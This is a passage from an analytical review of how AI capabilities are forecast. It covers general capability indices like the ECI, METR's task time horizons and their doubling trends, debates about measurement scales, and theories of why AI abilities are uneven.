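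As a check, Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend from the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They chose the least favourable date, since every model that later advanced the frontier in their data was a reasoning model. But more recent ECI scores make the error look larger. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Even at 6 points a year, a forecaster starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 would have expected about 137 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.

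The extrapolation from October 2025 has done better so far. On the ECI scale, 0.55 units is about 13 points. The best model at that time scored 150.3, so the trend implied a score of about 161 by early August 2026. The best model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). A forecast of no change would have missed by 12 points, but repeating the previous year's rate of gain would have given 161.5, so fitting a trend did no better than that simple rule. The comparison covers only released models, and Anthropic's internal index scores accelerated over much the same period.

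This record is evidence against the strong form of the claim, at least against the idea that overall scores rise without any regularity. But the 2024 error shows that a change in training methods can still break the trend within months.

### Predicting tasks outside the index

The best evidence that a general score carries over to other tasks is how well it predicts METR's time horizons, which are based on tasks that were not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion formula to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and tested it on the rest. The general score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (*R*² = 0.85). The science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath did better, at 0.97, but on only about ten models. Combining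 many benchmarks therefore usually predicted performance on a new set of tasks better than using one.

Factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together, supports the same conclusion. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. The lowest loading (a benchmark's correlation with the factor) was about 0.76, so the factor explained at least about 58% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. Someone who knew only a model's general ability could have made a reasonable guess at its score on any of the ten.

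A model trained for specific tests could get a high general score without having general ability. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that AI companies report results on with benchmarks they do not report. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Most of these results describe how well one number summarises known scores. The Rosetta Stone model, for example, has an average *R*² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but those same scores helped to set each benchmark's difficulty and slope. A forecaster doesn't have the difficulty or slope of a new task. The formula still implies that two models with the same capability should get the same score on it, but the forecaster cannot use the formula to predict that score. Scores can differ widely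 even within mathematics. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 mini that scored 78% on a set of mock maths competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath.

The gap is widest for tasks that AI cannot yet do. In the current ECI, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best model scores 1% on a new benchmark with a slope like ARC-AGI's, models need another 22 points to reach 50%, which would take about 1.6 years at 14 points a year. With a slope like WeirdML's, they need 57 points and about 4.1 years. Scores near zero provide almost no evidence about which slope is right. Ho and colleagues suspect that their statistical model overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few AI models have done well on them yet. They suggest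 that, for forecasting a single benchmark, extrapolating its own scores may sometimes be more useful than using the general trend.

### Evidence for more than one dimension

A single scale also assumes that all models share the same relative strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude models did better than their general capability implied and some Gemini models did worse. The pattern was reversed on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed essentially the same data and found that two dimensions explain most of the variation. The one that explains more is close to general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

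Earlier studies of language models also disagree about how many dimensions ability has. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51, so each accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. The 2026 study that found a single factor treats the result as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. A general factor found in ten similar tests is weak evidence of how a model will perform on a different kind of task.

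The strength of the general factor also depends on which models are sampled. It will be strong in a sample that ranges from tiny models to the best available, because the best beat the tiny ones at nearly everything. Frontier models are much closer together. In the Rosetta Stone data, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress. Differences in specialisation can easily outweigh a gap that small, so a general score is least useful for choosing among the models that most forecasts are about.

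Specialisation may also affect the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found that progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on WeirdML. WeirdML gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, though it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. It also warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

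Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, it does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The indices can reveal a sudden jump in one field, or a family of models catching up in it. But the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace, so they cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering over the long run.

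### Matching abilities to the demands of a task

Another approach estimates how hard a task is from its content, before any model attempts it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, replaces the single scale with 18, each with a written rubric. The scales cover several kinds of knowledge and abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds. In the version used by *Scales++* (2025), the language model GPT-4o reads each test question and rates its demand for each ability from 0 to 5. A model's results on many rated questions then show the level of demand at which the model starts to fail.

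A model might cope with demands up to level 4 in verbal comprehension but only level 2 in spatial reasoning. It should then manage a contract review rated 4 for verbal comprehension and 0 for spatial reasoning, but fail at a furniture-assembly problem rated 2 and 4. These predictions require no earlier results on either task. According to the *ADELE technical blog* (ADeLe is the annotation method), the ratings also help show whether a benchmark tests the abilities its designers intended.

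Zhou and colleagues train programs called assessors to predict from these ratings whether a model will succeed, and *Scales++* says the method can predict performance on new task instances. This is an advantage over the ECI, which can place a benchmark on its scale only after models have been scored on it. But a new instance is usually another question like those in benchmarks, and much of the work people want AI to do does not come as a set of questions that anyone could rate.

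In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems on 18 abilities, using rated benchmark questions. They tested the method on synthetic agents whose abilities they knew. Rating every workplace task in the same way was impractical, so they asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was for their tasks. They then combined these weights with the AI profiles to get a suitability score.

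How important an ability is to a task is different from the level the task requires. Suppose that a system has levels of 5, 5 and 1 in three abilities, and that employees weight their importance at 45%, 45% and 10%. The weighted average is 4.6 out of 5, but the system will still fail if the task needs at least level 3 in the third ability. Prunty and colleagues say that their scores do not test whether a system meets such thresholds. They recommend using the scores to choose what to try out first, not as a substitute for a trial.

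They also found that workplace activities draw largely on a shared core of abilities, and that AI performance varies more from one ability to another than from one model family to another. If most jobs need much the same abilities, importance weights will do little to separate the tasks that AI can do from those it cannot, though the levels of ability that tasks demand might separate them better.

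Profiles therefore offer a way around the weak form of the claim only if someone rates the new task correctly and the model's failures follow from the rated demands. A forecast for a later year also needs a trend for each relevant ability, which is harder to establish than a trend in one overall score.

### Order without equal units

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no current measure of AI has equal units, meaning units that represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. The argument so far has treated the units as equal. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If one pupil gets six answers out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but calling that pupil 50% better would be absurd. Claims that AI progress is exponential, steady or slowing depend on the size of the units,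 so on Lewis's view they partly reflect the choice of scale.

The following table shows the best ECI score at six-month intervals and the corresponding performance on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, expressed as a percentage, odds and a logit. The percentages are calculated from the ECI formula, and actual test results would be less regular. The odds are the share of successes divided by the share of failures, and the logit, in the last column, is the natural logarithm of the odds.

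| End of month | Best ECI score | Expected score | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 136.6 | 14% | 0.16 | −1.84 |
| March 2025 | 144.6 | 46% | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| September 2025 | 150.0 | 72% | 2.6 | 0.97 |
| March 2026 | 158.6 | 94% | 15.8 | 2.76 |

On a linear axis, the score rises by 32 points, then 26, then 22, so progress seems to be slowing. On a logit axis, the gains are 1.68, 1.13 and 1.80, which shows no slowdown. The odds grow about a hundredfold in 18 months. In all three columns, the models are in the same order and pass the 50% mark at the same time.

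The ECI is effectively a logit axis. Its statistical model treats a rise from 27% to 50% on any benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%, after allowing for the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Lewis sees no good reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all follow a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the AI models. The Rosetta Stone results may show this problem, since they put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at nearly twice the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users were less impressed by the later step. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases in between made it less noticeable, or that the early estimates are unreliable. Lewis thinks the distances between AI models on the scale are largely a product of the statistical model's assumptions.

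Lewis applies the same reasoning to the ECI, which rises in a roughly straight line, and METR's time horizon, which rises exponentially. In Lewis's view, they are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, since the logarithm of the time horizon closely follows the total score on METR's tasks. Taking the time horizon as a direct measure of capability would also imply, oddly, that the single update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) brought more progress than the whole earlier history of AI.

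Even the acceleration of 2024 could come partly from the benchmarks used to measure it. Those released since the start of that year have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many focus on multi-step reasoning, at which newer models excel. Lewis considers this explanation far from proven. The steeper slopes could also be genuine, in which case the ECI formula would correctly allow for them. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations gives some reason for caution, because it detected one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

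Epoch AI's *FAQ* is more optimistic. It describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and treats a change in slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. But it adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. It is therefore unclear how a steady rise in the index translates into useful work.

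One reader of Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, replied that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis. Another pointed out that temperature, Lewis's example of a proper scale, also took a long time to settle, and that engineers use imperfect measures if these predict the outcomes they need. Lewis accepts some of this, acknowledging that the exact choice of function makes only a minor difference to the broad trend. A straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the benchmark data as well as the logistic curve does (*R*² of 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the curve).

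The engineers' standard seems the right one for forecasts about single tasks. The choice of axis doesn't affect whether a model will score 80% on a particular benchmark by a particular date, but it does affect how a forecaster extends the trend. Extending the average gain in the table by another six months gives a score of 99% on the logit axis and an impossible 121% on the linear axis. Forecasters can choose between such methods by checking which predicts later results best. Epoch AI tested eight curves this way on its four measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best on the three measures that had accelerated, but several other curves did nearly as well, so the test could not establish a precise growth rate. Lewis's objection is much more damaging to claims about how fast "capability" itself is growing, because no later test result could settle them.

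### Gaps in the measurement record

Combining more benchmarks would help if their errors were independent. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post raising the equal-units objection, suggests that they are not, and that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might be worth only about three pieces of evidence. It also notes that some models solve fewer of FrontierMath's easier problems than other models do but more of its hardest ones, so the order of difficulty differs between models even within one benchmark.

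*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined how well the public record supports forecasts that tie ability to resources or dates. The audit covered 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Training compute was available for 43 of them and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven had both. The overlap is small because developers of closed models seldom disclose compute, and none of the 35 open-weight systems (whose parameters anyone can download) had a time horizon. Even a smooth curve through seven points cannot show whether compute, better methods or different data caused the improvement.

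The sources are also concentrated. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that this concentration is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. The METR results are useful, but they share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all 52. The sample is not a census, and Costa does not present the percentages as describing the whole field. The percentages also apply less directly to the ECI, which needs no compute data and draws on dozens of benchmarks.

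The audit's findings about links between tests are relevant to the ECI. Seven systems had results on both the old and new versions of METR's task set. On a logarithmic scale, the slope relating their new results to their old ones was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. With that slope, an eightfold difference between two models on the old version becomes about a twelvefold difference on the new one. If a forecaster added new results to a series of old ones without correcting for this, progress would seem to speed up after the switch even if its real pace had not changed.

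Costa also compared MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six systems tested on both. The slope was 0.98 on a logit scale, which would suggest a simple shift in difficulty, but 1.31 on a linear scale and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. With so few shared systems, either comparison could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take between 23 and 31 shared systems, and recommends that researchers choose them in advance, from different developers and across the full range of scores.

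## The length of tasks AI can complete, measured over time

METR's time horizon uses human working time, a more familiar unit than ECI points. A forecast on this scale describes a length of work, such as a 40-hour programming project, so it seems closer to describing actual tasks. But length is only one property of a task, and how METR measures it limits what a forecaster can conclude.

### How METR measures a time horizon

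Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour research engineering problems from RE-Bench. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data between formats, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

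METR hired professionals who had, on average, about five years of relevant experience and timed them on the tasks. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where no attempt succeeded, METR's researchers estimated the time. Each model tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

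METR then fits a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, β is the slope, and σ is the logistic function from the ECI formula. This formula measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, instead of estimating it from the models' own scores. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

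Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, which implies a slope of about 0.86. The formula predicts that it will succeed on 95% of ten-minute tasks, 36% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks. The model fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones, so the horizon is not a limit. The horizon also differs from the time the model spends working, since AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

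The human times also describe people new to the project. On a small set of METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, and AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

### Which tasks are in the successful half

A model that succeeds in half of its attempts at two-hour tasks can be much more reliable on some of those tasks than on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included its horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

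*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task, either every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. A statistical model that treated the attempts as independent predicted about 60%. Success therefore depends heavily on something about the particular task other than its length.

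This might still help a forecaster, because different models largely succeed on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results, although some of this is because short tasks are easier for all of them. The correlation is evidence that tasks have a roughly fixed order of difficulty.

But the order can be hard to see among the tasks that a model has not yet mastered. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once on six of the 34 tasks that METR has made public. In a March research note, METR (2026) compared Opus 4.5's results with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

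| Public task | Source | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local research, "which does worse" | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| NanoGPT chat reinforcement learning | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Rust CodeContests inference | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Fix embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

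Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at three of these tasks. Its successor failed every attempt at one, succeeded in 83% of attempts at another, and succeeded in every attempt at the third. Opus 4.5's scores on the three tasks were the same, so a forecaster could not have used them to predict these differences. With thousands of attempts, a forecaster might have found small differences in Opus 4.5's pass rates, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but METR makes only a handful.

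The kind of task would have been a better guide. Performance improved greatly on all four RE-Bench tasks in the table, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimisation, which is what RE-Bench tests. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Someone who knew that the new model was much better at optimisation could have predicted these gains as a group, which fits the weak form of the claim.

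### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161), or about every 4.3 months. The rate is faster partly because the measurement starts later and partly because of the new tasks, since the old set gave 165 days for the same period. From 2024 on, the doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones.

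The change of tasks moved the models in different directions. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old task set | New task set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
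| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The two task sets share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out. Rapid growth on both is therefore weaker confirmation than rapid growth on two separate sets would be.

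Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again in their November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added some that would take people far longer than any in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

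These doubling times lead to very different forecasts. In November 2025, 13 months before the end of 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 13 months | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.9 | 18 hours |
| 4.3 months | 3.0 | 41 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.6 | 61 hours |

For METR's November update, 12 months on, doubling times of seven, 4.3 and 3.6 months project horizons of 16, 35 and 50 hours. If a working week means about 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was well above the first projection and between the other two. The result does not test the 3.6-month rate, because METR included the latest models when estimating it. The 4.3-month rate was public in January, so extending it was a forecast, and it came fairly close. That counts against the strong form of the claim, although the comparison is approximate because the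 tasks changed.

### Too few long tasks

The tasks in the January 2026 set were too short for the models that followed. Only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. None was longer than 30 hours. This shortage of long tasks is why the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

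With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the apparent pace of progress. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench results. For most other models, the change was no more than 5–10%. Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes two and a half months earlier, so the 12-hour estimate implies a doubling time of less than two months, while the lower estimate implies about four and a half months, which is close to the existing trend.

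The original set had a similar weakness at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, mostly cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning engineering, so solving one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon. It argued that AI companies train heavily on these kinds of task, so the horizon measures what they are focusing on and is unlikely to apply to other work. It did not accuse the companies of training for the plot.

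The estimates also depend on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The altered results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Across a range of reasonable curves, METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and about 2 at 80%. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

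The 80% horizon is especially uncertain, and it matters more to anyone who wants to rely on a model. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, concluded that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high because METR ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. METR's own alternative curves often raise those figures. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) described the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

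### Errors in the human times

METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate. METR calculates that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example of how wrong estimates can be, in which the data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

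Random errors of this size widen the intervals and also affect the estimates themselves. The tasks with the longest listed times are likely to include many whose times METR has overestimated, which inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in the human times affect the results. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the intervals around the models' horizons by 14%. METR also ignores failed human attempts, even though a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish the task. Including these attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the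 horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is more robust because it depends only on ratios. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is also 2.3 times too long, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months with a 4.3-month doubling time, or a little over eight months with a seven-month doubling time.

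An error that grows with task length is more serious. If METR overestimated the times for only the longest tasks by a factor of two, the series would contain one doubling that never happened. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most long tasks have no measured times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. The trend could also understate growth if stronger engineers tended to take on the harder tasks, because the times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

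### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Human time is generally a good guide to difficulty on METR's software tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI systems' average success. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether difficulty rises in a straight line with that logarithm by fitting a model that allowed a curve, using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks.

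They found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly in a straight line outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves were also better than METR's at predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, especially for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

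This flat stretch probably helps explain why GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half when METR changed the tasks. If a model's success rate is almost the same on 3-minute and 15-minute tasks, a small change in its results can move the 50% point a long way. GPT-4 is also near the start of the trend since 2023, so an unstable estimate for it affects the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into human time, the points almost matched METR's original chart, and were closer to it than their own corrected time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on these tasks better than it measures the length of task a model can do. This is close to Lewis's argument that the time horizon and a benchmark score show the same thing on different axes.

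They also see no reason to expect the relationship to stay straight for tasks longer than those METR has tested. If difficulty hardly rises between one-week and one-month tasks, a modest improvement in models could make the horizon jump. If it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while models keep improving. A trend fitted to shorter tasks cannot show which will happen.

A simple mechanism could explain exponential growth in task length. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a task as a series of steps that must all succeed, each with a small, independent chance of error ε. The horizon, the number of steps at which a model succeeds half the time, is then about 0.69/ε, so it doubles whenever the error rate halves. An error rate of 1% gives 69 steps, and 0.5% gives about 138.

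The mechanism fits the trend better than it fits individual tasks. It implies that an 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR finds between a quarter and a sixth. It also implies that errors happen by chance, so repeated attempts at a task near the horizon should often have different results. Instead, models tend to succeed every time or fail every time. Some tasks evidently contain an obstacle that a model cannot get past on any attempt, and a falling average error rate does not show when models will get past it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems, likewise treats the horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, not as a measurement of how models solve problems.

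### Extending the trend to month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They noted that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. Going from 40 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours takes just over two doublings. The horizon would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if it doubled every seven months, both earlier than the original central estimate.

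Longer extrapolations depend more on the shape of the curve. The reanalysis that criticised the 80% horizons found that four shapes fitted the past data equally well. If growth stayed exponential at a constant rate, the horizon would reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. If the growth rate rose, it would get there between July 2028 and March 2032. METR had found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that does not rule out every curve that grows faster than an exponential.

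It is also unclear what a horizon of several months or years would mean, so a forecaster could predict one correctly and still not know what work the AI could do. METR's tasks up to January 2026 were self-contained and involved no repeated exchanges with a person, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. METR therefore concludes that there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone.

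### Other kinds of work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR tests models on unrealistic software tasks and measures how long those tasks take people using a very small, biased sample of its own peers. It accepts that METR has been open about how unrealistic the tasks are, but not about the sample.

METR agrees that its tasks are more self-contained and better defined than most real work. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This is evidence that the trend does not depend on perfectly tidy tasks, but it does not cover very messy ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*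 (2026) notes that the average score was only 3.2 out of 16 and that no task scored above 8.

METR acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than the professionals it hired. It argues that this matters little for the trend, because its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error related to task length would not change the doubling time much. ErnestScribbler's results mostly support this argument. The choice of people is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that a model can do five-hour tasks than to the claim that horizons double every few months.

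The trend still has to apply to the kind of work in question. METR's 2025 comparison across domains found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the time horizons themselves differed widely in length. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

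If AI improves at the same rate in two fields, the weaker field trails the stronger by a fixed delay. A 40-fold to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years at one doubling every 4.3 months. A forecaster could then predict roughly when AI would be as capable at computer use as it is at software today. But the rates can differ even between two sets of software tasks. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suspected that part of the difference arose because the human time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench tasks were too low.

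In some fields, how long a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak relationship between the two for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate. METR does not know why. For work like this, even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would be little help in predicting which jobs AI will be able to do. METR's November update also found that models remained weaker on tasks requiring judgment than on coding.

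## Tests of judgment and explanations of uneven ability

The weakness in judgment that METR found is an example of jaggedness, meaning that a system does some hard tasks well but fails at some easier ones. Jagged abilities can still be predictable. If AI regularly mastered tasks with some identifiable property before tasks without it, a forecaster could use that property to estimate how soon AI would manage a new task, even with no trend for that task. Erdil prefers this method for tasks that AI does very poorly.

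### Properties that might predict what AI learns first

The most popular candidate is automatic checking, on which reinforcement learning depends heavily. A checker also helps after training, because the system can try repeatedly and keep only what works. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. If a program can recognise a correct proof, 500 independent attempts will produce at least one 99.3% of the time. Without the program, the model has 500 candidate proofs and little idea which to submit. (The calculation assumes that the chance is above zero, and METR's repeated attempts suggest that on many tasks it is close to zero.)

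A second possible explanation is abundant training data. Language models learn to translate, summarise and write fluent prose mainly from existing human text, even though no program can reliably mark an essay. If this explanation is right, AI should have trouble with skills that leave few traces in the data. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attribute jaggedness to brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, such as metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), lifelong learning and emotional intelligence. They argue that current benchmarks mostly do not measure these functions, and that the large neuroscience datasets that might help to train them do not exist yet.

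Short feedback loops might matter too. A test suite shows within seconds whether a program works, but it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction is any good. In one year, a learner could complete about 50,000 ten-minute rounds of trial and correction, but only one year-long round. Running many year-long trials at once would give more results, but the learner couldn't use the results of one trial to improve the others.

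Moravec's observation, which Erdil also uses, suggests that AI will gain abilities in a different order. Evolution has refined vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning for far less time, so AI should do well at abstract work early, whether or not a program can check the results.

Programming has all four properties. It has automatic tests, a huge amount of public code and fast feedback, and it is a very recent human activity. AI's strength at programming therefore cannot show which property matters most.

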